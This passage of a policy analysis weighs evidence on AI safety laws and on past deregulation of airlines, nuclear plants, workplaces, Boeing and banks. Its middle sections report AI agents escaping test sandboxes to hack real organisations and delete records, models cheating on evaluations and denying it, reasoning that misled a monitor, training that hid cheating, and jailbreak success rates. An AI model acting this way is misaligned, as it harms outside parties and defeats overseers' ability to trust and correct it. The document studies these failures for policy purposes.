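There is also no group of similar developers that the rules didn't affect. SB 53 began to apply to all the large American developers on the same day, and most of them also sell in Europe. The Future of Life Institute's comparison also included the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but they differ from the American companies in their government, access to chips and customers. A difference in conduct could therefore have many causes other than SB 53.

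The hardest problem is that the laws are meant to prevent something that has not happened. Even moderately rare events, such as deaths involving driverless cars, take a lot of experience to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND research organisation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 270 million miles would have produced about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

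The same method gives almost no information about AI catastrophes. If they happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*^(−*rT*). Four years passed without one after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the same 95% level, that record is compatible with any rate from near zero to 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months. The record would be the same whether a law had halved the risk or had no effect.

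## Whether the required safeguards keep AI systems under control

There have been no AI catastrophes to count, but researchers can study the safeguards that laws and company frameworks call for. If a safeguard doesn't work, removing the rule that requires it adds little risk. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is fairly good that misuse filters and limits on what a model can access work. The evidence is weaker for pre-release tests, which missed some of the most serious misbehaviour in that period.

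### Testing for dangerous abilities

Safety frameworks depend on developers finding out what a model can do before many people use it. Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for inconclusive test results, like those from the biology tests that contributed to its change of policy in February. It treated the models with unclear results as dangerous and applied its stricter safeguards.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, it activated its biological and chemical safeguards without definitive evidence that the model needed them. Several companies did the same in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

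An inconclusive safety test can still protect people if the developer must show that a model is safe before leaving out a safeguard, because the safeguard then stays in place. If a regulator must instead show that the model is dangerous before requiring the safeguard, the developer can release the model without it after the same test result.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, whereas most tests of a model's biological ability have it answer questions. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

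Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate how a biologist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training and a stocked laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group they came from. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

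| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion of the core tasks that the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

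Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

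The result is dated because the models participants used were all more than a year behind the best by December 2026. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. A skilled user might get more out of the same models, while a real attacker would face problems that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

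The trial suggests that question-and-answer tests overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a beginner. A rule based on such tests would have required strict safeguards somewhat early. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but they are too slow to replace question-and-answer tests. This trial's results came out six months after it ended.

### Tests that models cheat on

Tests of hacking ability have a different problem. They often require a model to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer, and a model can pass by finding the text elsewhere. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 23 such tasks to 22 frontier models and audited 1,518 attempts one by one. Under normal conditions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

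Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and the scores alone do not reveal it. Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating, in one case in 0.3% of the records. Strict instructions not to cheat, with a warning that cheats would fail, reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that all five models it examined on hacking tasks also cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them did not admit it when asked.

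Underestimating a model would be more dangerous than overestimating it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a developer could fail to detect a dangerous ability before release. A test score required by law could therefore be too high or too low. Also giving independent auditors a legal right to see the full records would improve the chance of catching the mistake.

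### Filters against misuse

A filter blocks certain requests and answers whether or not the user could have done anything with them, so it can be used without first determining how dangerous the model is. Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the full set of safeguards at that level was feasible at a reasonable cost, but it expected that one company would find it difficult or impossible to protect against misuse by governments.

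Outside tests give some idea of how strong AI models' safeguards are. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the success rate against Neon was 6.2%.

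Those rates are low for one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5.7% the attacker has an even chance after about 12 attempts, and at 1.4% after about 50. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers can learn from their failures, but repeated attempts also give the developer time to notice and close the account. For this reason, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists account enforcement and monitoring after launch alongside filters.

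One success may also give an attacker only a small part of what a weapon requires. In the biology trial, beginners had eight weeks of help from models whose developers had turned off the safety classifiers, and it still made little measurable difference. Filters on those models probably prevented few disasters. Filters will prevent more if newer models give better help, so the case for requiring them gets stronger as models improve.

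Filters also block some legitimate work, especially by the security defenders Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. Developers can, however, give vetted organisations a less restricted version of the model. Filters offer no protection once the model's weights are public.

### Models that entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, some tests meant to measure the dangers of AI caused harm. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

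Within a week, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute disclosed more cases, both on the same day, according to Constantin (2026) in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. In one, an agent faked identities to plant malware, and in another, an agent broke into a real website. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

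In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had happened in January. It then searched 481 million records and found no other as serious. All four cases happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the hacking filters used in released versions.

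In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used a password or similar credential from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it concluded that the accounts were real. When Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

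In July, Anthropic described these incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own account of what they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

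These cases count as deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale because people could contain them. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide evidence, coordinated with each other or pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise. It signed an agreement for METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate independently with access to records and staff. The independent investigation matters because almost everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them.

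The incidents weaken the case for rules that rely on testing before release. Anthropic had audited these models, but the audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never run an exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether the setting was real and offered no permitted way to succeed.

Anthropic has since built such tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do in a real one. Developers can add a test for each failure they have seen, but preventing an irreversible loss requires a test that detects the danger before the first failure.

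Some security experts see the incidents as a problem of ordinary containment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary from the security company Sophos, argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that sceptics also point out that people had instructed the models to hack something.

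Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Poor isolation therefore does not explain the incident. Agents built on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Many useful agents need the internet, so developers cannot always solve the problem by cutting off access.

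### Monitoring what models do and write

When an agent needs broad access, its developer can have other software monitor it and intervene. Anthropic checked whether its current protections would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth.

| Protection | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| Monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Hacking filters from the released model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
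| Filters on autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding product | Would have blocked two |
| Monitor that later reads the model's written reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness | Would have caught two but missed Mythos 5 |

This test is direct evidence that some safeguards can stop the kind of behaviour that worries people. But the conditions were favourable, because Anthropic ran the test on incidents it already understood, and some of these monitors were new. A fair test would use failures the monitors' designers had not seen.

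The last row is the most troubling, since the model's biased reasoning also misled the monitor, which missed the worst of the three incidents. Written reasoning is still valuable evidence, but only as long as the model writes down what it is doing. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more cheating than watching its actions and outputs alone.

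Google found that training can weaken this link. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa discuss a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. This was a small run that did not feed into any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

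- The model used words associated with cheating 61% less often by the end of the run.
- Features of its solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common.
- The share of cheats that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise is a fair measure of how much more the model cheated, the number of cheats it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 out of every 100 at the start to about 46 out of 126 by the end. Anyone who counted only its written mentions of cheating would have thought it was becoming more honest. In a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

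It is only one small experiment, but it suggests how a safety rule could backfire. If a law judged developers by how rarely their models write about cheating, a company could comply by training the models to stop mentioning it, and would lose one of its best ways to supervise them. Google cites the finding as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator could likewise protect access to the reasoning and judge the model by its actions.

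### How often agents cheat

Cheating matters outside tests because an agent that cheats to finish a task is ignoring what its user wanted. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work by running each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeating each version five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

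| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This range is the best evidence that developers can reduce cheating. Some of the strongest models are also among those that cheat least, so cheating is not an unavoidable result of making agents more capable. Google's two models are almost as far apart as the best and worst in the table, so how careful each company is doesn't fully explain the range.

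Companies that use agents heavily could see many cheats even at the lowest rate. Over 10,000 similar tasks, a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 cheats, and 62.8% would mean 6,280. Most would be harmless, and everyday work may offer fewer chances to cheat than these scenarios do. But the benchmark can't show how often a model would do something as extreme as Mythos 5 did, because 25 scenarios are too few to reveal rare behaviour.

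The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers. It also reports Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Most public data on model safety comes from the developers, so a rule requiring independent measurements would give customers and regulators data they largely lack.

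### What employees say about unreleased models

Outsiders can run such tests only on models they can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

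OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

These employees know more about the models than any outsider, but no one else can check their account. Their account is consistent with the incidents, one of which involved an unreleased Anthropic model about as capable as Mythos 5. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's reply is a good argument against relying on that restriction.

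### Which requirements have evidence behind them

Supporters and skeptics of strict rules can both cite Anthropic's incidents, and each side is right about a different safeguard. Supporters can point out that the incidents happened with the filters off and the isolation broken, and that the company's later checks suggest working safeguards would have stopped them. Skeptics can point out that Anthropic tested its models before release, much as a law might require, and got no warning.

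Limits on access have the clearest support, because a model that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone through it. Stix and colleagues also recommended such limits before the incidents. Filters have the next clearest support, because both an outside tester and Anthropic's own review found that they block most of what they target. Live monitoring did well in one developer's test, but that result still needs independent confirmation.

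The evidence for tests of ability is weaker. They can provide useful evidence that a model may be dangerous, but they can't show that it is safe. Tests of behaviour can help compare models and reveal common faults, as Gray Swan's do, but they failed to predict the worst incidents of 2026. A law that treated passing a test as proof of safety could therefore encourage risk compensation.

The case for the other requirements rests mostly on plausibility. A developer can presumably shut down a model on its own computers, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, but someone first has to notice that something is wrong. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the company discovered the January case seven months later. Securing weights against ordinary thieves is sensible, but there is a limit to what a law could demand, given RAND's conclusion about the most capable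 states.

OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery of other incidents, although disclosure alone doesn't restrain a model. Anthropic found its first three incidents only after OpenAI had announced its own, and urged other developers to run similar searches. California's law had not required OpenAI's announcement, so a broader duty to report could make such discoveries depend less on a company's willingness to disclose embarrassing incidents.

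The California and New York laws let developers choose their safeguards, so they do not specifically require isolation, filters or live monitoring. Repealing the laws would remove a legal obstacle to dropping a filter that a developer had promised to use, but would not itself turn off any filters.

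## What happened when other industries loosened their safety rules

AI rules are too new for us to know whether companies drop their precautions after a repeal, or whether disasters follow. Older industries have longer records. Governments have relaxed rules for airlines, power companies, aircraft makers and banks, and have enforced workplace rules unevenly enough for researchers to compare the results.

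"Deregulation" can mean loosening either economic or safety regulation. Economic regulation controls prices or decides which companies may enter a market, while safety regulation controls how companies protect people from harm. In 1978 the United States began to abolish its economic regulation of airlines, which let them choose their own fares and routes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went on certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and checking maintenance. Because the airlines' safety rules stayed in place, their deregulation does not show that loosening safety rules is safe.

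Weakening an AI safety rule is mostly safety deregulation rather than economic deregulation, since governments have never set AI developers' prices. Loosening a licensing requirement is a partial exception, because a licence both imposes precautions and limits who may compete.

### Airlines after 1978

Critics of airline deregulation in 1978 feared that price competition would squeeze profits and lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. Rose (1991) tested this in *Fear of Flying?* by fitting a trend to the accident rate of large American airlines from 1955 to 1977 and comparing later years with it. Accidents per million departures kept falling at about the rate the old trend predicted, and she found no statistically significant change after deregulation. The rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, which she thought might be chance or an early warning. Later figures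 suggest it was chance. *Airline Safety*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports 46 fatal accidents involving American carriers in the 1970s and 30 in the 1990s, although people flew far more by then.

A falling accident rate could still hide some harm if better technology prevented more accidents than careless airlines caused. One way to check is to look at the causes of accidents. Rose cites work by Oster and Zorn, who found that the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, while their rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%. If airlines had been neglecting maintenance, those accidents should have fallen least. Another study she cites, of 42 jet engines, found that airlines left more time between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of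 the earlier maintenance had apparently made no difference to safety.

The results are less reassuring for airlines that entered the market after 1978. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was about 1 in 11.8 million flights on an established airline and 1 in 870,000 on a new one. But the new airlines' figure is based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different one of the 19 airlines, so chance could have changed it a great deal. Most studies found that the new airlines did no worse than the established ones in total accidents.

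In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among the smaller ones. A rise in an airline's operating margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the next year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. This supports the worry that competition reduces safety, even though the industry as a whole became safer. Rose suggests that the FAA may have watched the largest airlines more closely, which would help explain why their safety depended less on their profits.

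In the late 1970s, the FAA tightened its safety rules for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. It required better-qualified pilots, more crew training and more maintenance, and for the first time listed the equipment each flight had to carry. Passenger deaths per million boardings then fell by more than half, mostly because there were fewer accidents from the causes the new rules addressed. Rose calls the apparent effect dramatic. However, accidents at the established jet airlines fell by a similar amount over the same years without a comparable change in their rules, so commuter airlines might have become much safer anyway.

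Deregulating air fares may have reduced road deaths, because flying is much safer than driving and some people chose to fly instead of drive when tickets became cheaper. One estimate was about 1,700 fewer road deaths a year. Rose thought this implausibly high, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, which exceeds the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. As with Germany's nuclear phase-out, much of the effect on safety came from what people used instead.

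There is only weak evidence that airlines stayed safe because passengers avoid dangerous ones. If that were the reason, the FAA's rules would matter less. After a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, one in three people who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided it for the first two weeks, but bookings were almost back to normal within eight weeks. After an earlier DC-10 crash, in Chicago in 1979, the manufacturer lost about 10% of its market value within days, and about another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Investors may have been reacting to what the regulator would do as much as to what passengers thought. Rose concluded that the evidence was not enough to separate the two effects.

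### Nuclear plants with new owners

American nuclear power went through a similar change around 2001. Utilities had charged customers regulated prices based on their costs, so they lost little if a reactor stood idle. When states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety rules stayed in force.

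Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety records changed at reactors that got new owners and at those that did not, which removes any trend that affected all reactors equally. The reactors with new owners had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, exposed their workers to less radiation, and produced more electricity. Her explanation is that the new owners improved maintenance because an accident that shuts a reactor costs a competitive owner its profits until the reactor restarts.

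The improvement is doubtful. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected what it identified as errors in the data and methods of this research, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The two studies give no sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous, and only weak evidence that they made them safer.

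The conditions on Hausman's result matter more for AI than the result itself. Her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep a faulty reactor running and lose nothing. She warns that the finding might not hold under looser safety rules. The law also limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, so profit alone would not make owners careful enough. An owner that expects to close a plant soon also has less reason to repair it.

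*Uranium Triangle*, a 2022 preprint, found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. The pattern held after many statistical controls. But reactors were not randomly assigned to long reviews, and a plant that opened late may also have had newer equipment or a more cautious owner. The study is suggestive evidence that slower licensing makes reactors somewhat safer, but it is little help in judging whether the gain was worth the delay.

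### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

The best evidence on safety enforcement comes from ordinary workplaces, because officials sometimes choose by lottery which ones to inspect. Without a lottery, comparisons can be badly misleading. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, which can make inspections appear to increase injuries. They also tend to visit just after a serious accident, when the injury rate would probably have fallen anyway, which can make inspections appear more effective than they are.

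California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in hazardous industries at random between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have inspected but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (plausible range 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more.

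The inspection study took its injury figures from workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that employers keep. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspectors often find a company's log incomplete and order it to record more, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even as it makes people safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the government fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Anyone who judges an AI reporting law by the number of incidents companies report will face the same problem.

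The study also looked for economic damage. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Employment was 2.7% higher at inspected companies, with a plausible range from 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher, which is strong evidence against large job losses. The estimate for sales was much less precise and did not rule out a fall of up to 8.4%, so the finding of "no detectable" harm is weak evidence about sales.

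The US Department of Labor later judged the study well done but rated its evidence on cause and effect as moderate. The lottery had picked the inspected companies, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they had to find their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip companies the lottery had chosen.

The federal government ran a larger programme that targeted workplaces with high injury rates for inspection, and several teams have studied it. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the programme's inspection lottery. Arnold Ventures, which funded that research, reports an earlier and more cautious analysis in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces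 on either side of the injury rate that triggered an inspection. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) used both methods.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Ventures | Lottery among 13,251 workplaces | 4% fewer serious injuries where inspections took place, just short of statistical significance |
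| Johnson and colleagues | Random inspections in the same programme | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |
| Li and Singleton | Workplaces just above and below the trigger | Fewer injuries that kept people from their normal work |
| Department of Labor | Lottery among 2,520 workplaces, and 7,045 above and below the trigger | No statistically significant effect |

The gap between 4% and 9% probably comes partly from the comparison group. In the three years after the lottery, inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost it, which makes inspections look less effective unless researchers adjust for these visits. The Arnold Ventures figure is not adjusted for them.

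The Department of Labor's null result does not contradict the others. Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design*, say that problems in running the trial left it too weak to detect effects large enough to matter for policy. A lottery among 13,251 workplaces could barely detect a 4% fall, so one among 2,520 had little chance of detecting a fall that size. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

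*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies from Europe and North America and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury, with a plausible range from 3% to 43%. That average probably overstates the benefit. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and most of the studies did not assign inspections at random. The two newest studies gave a reduction of 11%, closer to the results from studies that assigned inspections by lottery. A reduction of 4% to 11% seems a fair estimate.

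The review also reports that high penalties made enforcement more effective and low ones did not. That is a concern for New York's weakened RAISE Act, because its $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. Another study in the review found that companies caught breaking safety rules in one American state later broke fewer rules there but more in other states. AI developers are less able to shift violations this way because they mostly offer the same model everywhere, though they can vary how they release it, as Tesla varied its use of human drivers.

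None of these studies measured the effect of repealing safety rules, because every workplace in them, inspected or not, had to obey the same rules and could expect to be inspected eventually. Levine notes that his method cannot capture the effect of the threat of inspection, or of rules that companies follow without being inspected. Abolishing the rules could therefore do more harm than skipping one inspection.

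National trends can make cuts in safety inspections look harmless. German state inspectors made 624,014 company visits in 1991 and 133,564 in 2023, a fall of 79%. Yet fatal accidents at work fell over the long run, from 2,696 in 1970 to 351 in 2023. Schubert and colleagues point out that machines have replaced people in some dangerous jobs and that many workers have moved to safer industries. Deaths might have fallen further with more inspections, so these counts can't show whether the cuts did harm.

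### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and less than five months later another crashed in Ethiopia. Together the crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The crashes raised doubts about who had checked the aircraft. According to Good Morning America's coverage of the inquiry, the FAA delegated part of aircraft certification to the manufacturer under a programme that Congress had mandated. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives carried out checks on the government's behalf. The written safety standards remained, but the company had more control over how they were applied.

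The House Transportation Committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. It blamed the plane's two crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (summarized in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020).

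The committee also found a specific failure of delegation. In 2016, before the aircraft entered service, an authorised representative raised concerns that included repeated activation of MCAS. The representative worked for Boeing, whose product was at stake, and raised the concerns only inside the company, not with the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler.

An independent panel of aviation and safety experts that the US transport secretary set up after the second crash reached a different verdict on the system. In January 2020 the panel, called the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process for the MAX, and that neither the process nor delegation was broken, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. The committee still made 29 recommendations,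 including improvements to safety assessments and staffing. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* adds that the committee credited the system with contributing to the world's safest aviation and opposed any attempt to "systematically dismantle" it.

Both verdicts have some political slant, since Democratic staff wrote the House report and a Republican administration appointed the panel. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020), the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell welcomed some of the panel's recommendations but complained that the panel had defended "a system that is in clear need of improvement".

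The two inquiries agree on more than their conclusions suggest. If Boeing followed the process and the aircraft was still dangerous, the process did not catch the danger. The House report made this argument, calling two crashes of a "compliant airplane" clear evidence of a flawed system. The panel's best reply is that the FAA certified many other aircraft under delegation without such a disaster. There is no group of similar aircraft that the government checked alone to compare them with. Government engineers might have missed the fault too, since they would have relied on Boeing for much of their information.

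The California and New York laws delegate far more than the FAA did, because developers write their own safety frameworks and judge their own tests. An AI developer can comply fully and still release a dangerous model, just as Boeing could certify a dangerous aircraft. The 2016 warning is also a reason to legally protect employees who report a danger outside the company.

### Silicon Valley Bank

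Lawmakers and regulators loosened banking rules more deliberately. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed many of its requirements for banks between those two sizes. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress to raise the threshold, grew to more than $200 billion in assets under the lighter rules.

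Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. After it announced a loss in March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

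In April 2023, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. He blamed the bank's managers first. He also found that supervisors had been slow to see the bank's problems and slow to make it fix the ones they saw. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. He concluded that looser rules and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made the failure more likely.

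Before 2019, a bank of Silicon Valley Bank's size would have had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9% short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The old rule would therefore have forced it to hold more of these assets, or at least given supervisors a clear breach to act on. Barr acknowledged that stricter requirements might still not have saved the bank. A 30-day buffer offers limited protection when customers can withdraw a quarter of their deposits in a single day.

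Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, disputed the emphasis on looser rules. She objected that the review was one board member's work and that his colleagues had not reviewed it before publication. She put more weight on poor management and poor supervision under the rules that still applied. The 31 findings partly support her, because supervisors had found many faults without the stricter rules but had not made the bank correct them. But the two explanations overlap if, as Barr believed, the campaign to lighten the rules also discouraged supervisors from using the powers they still had.

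Most banks that got the same relief did not fail, so looser rules alone were not enough to cause a failure. But they may have removed a protection that a badly run bank needed. Legislators who relax a rule for a whole industry usually have its typical company in mind, but the damage may come from the worst one.

### What one disaster or a quiet decade can prove

The workplace studies gave clear numbers because injuries are common, but catastrophes are so rare that even a large increase in their likelihood would be very hard to detect in the record.

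Suppose a safety rule keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, and repealing it doubles the chance to 2%. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that repeal doubled the risk or left it unchanged. The last column in this table shows how much they should revise that view after *n* years without a catastrophe.

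| Years without a catastrophe | Probability if the risk stayed at 1% | Probability if it doubled to 2% | Chance that the risk doubled, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 30 | 74% | 55% | 42% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 27% |

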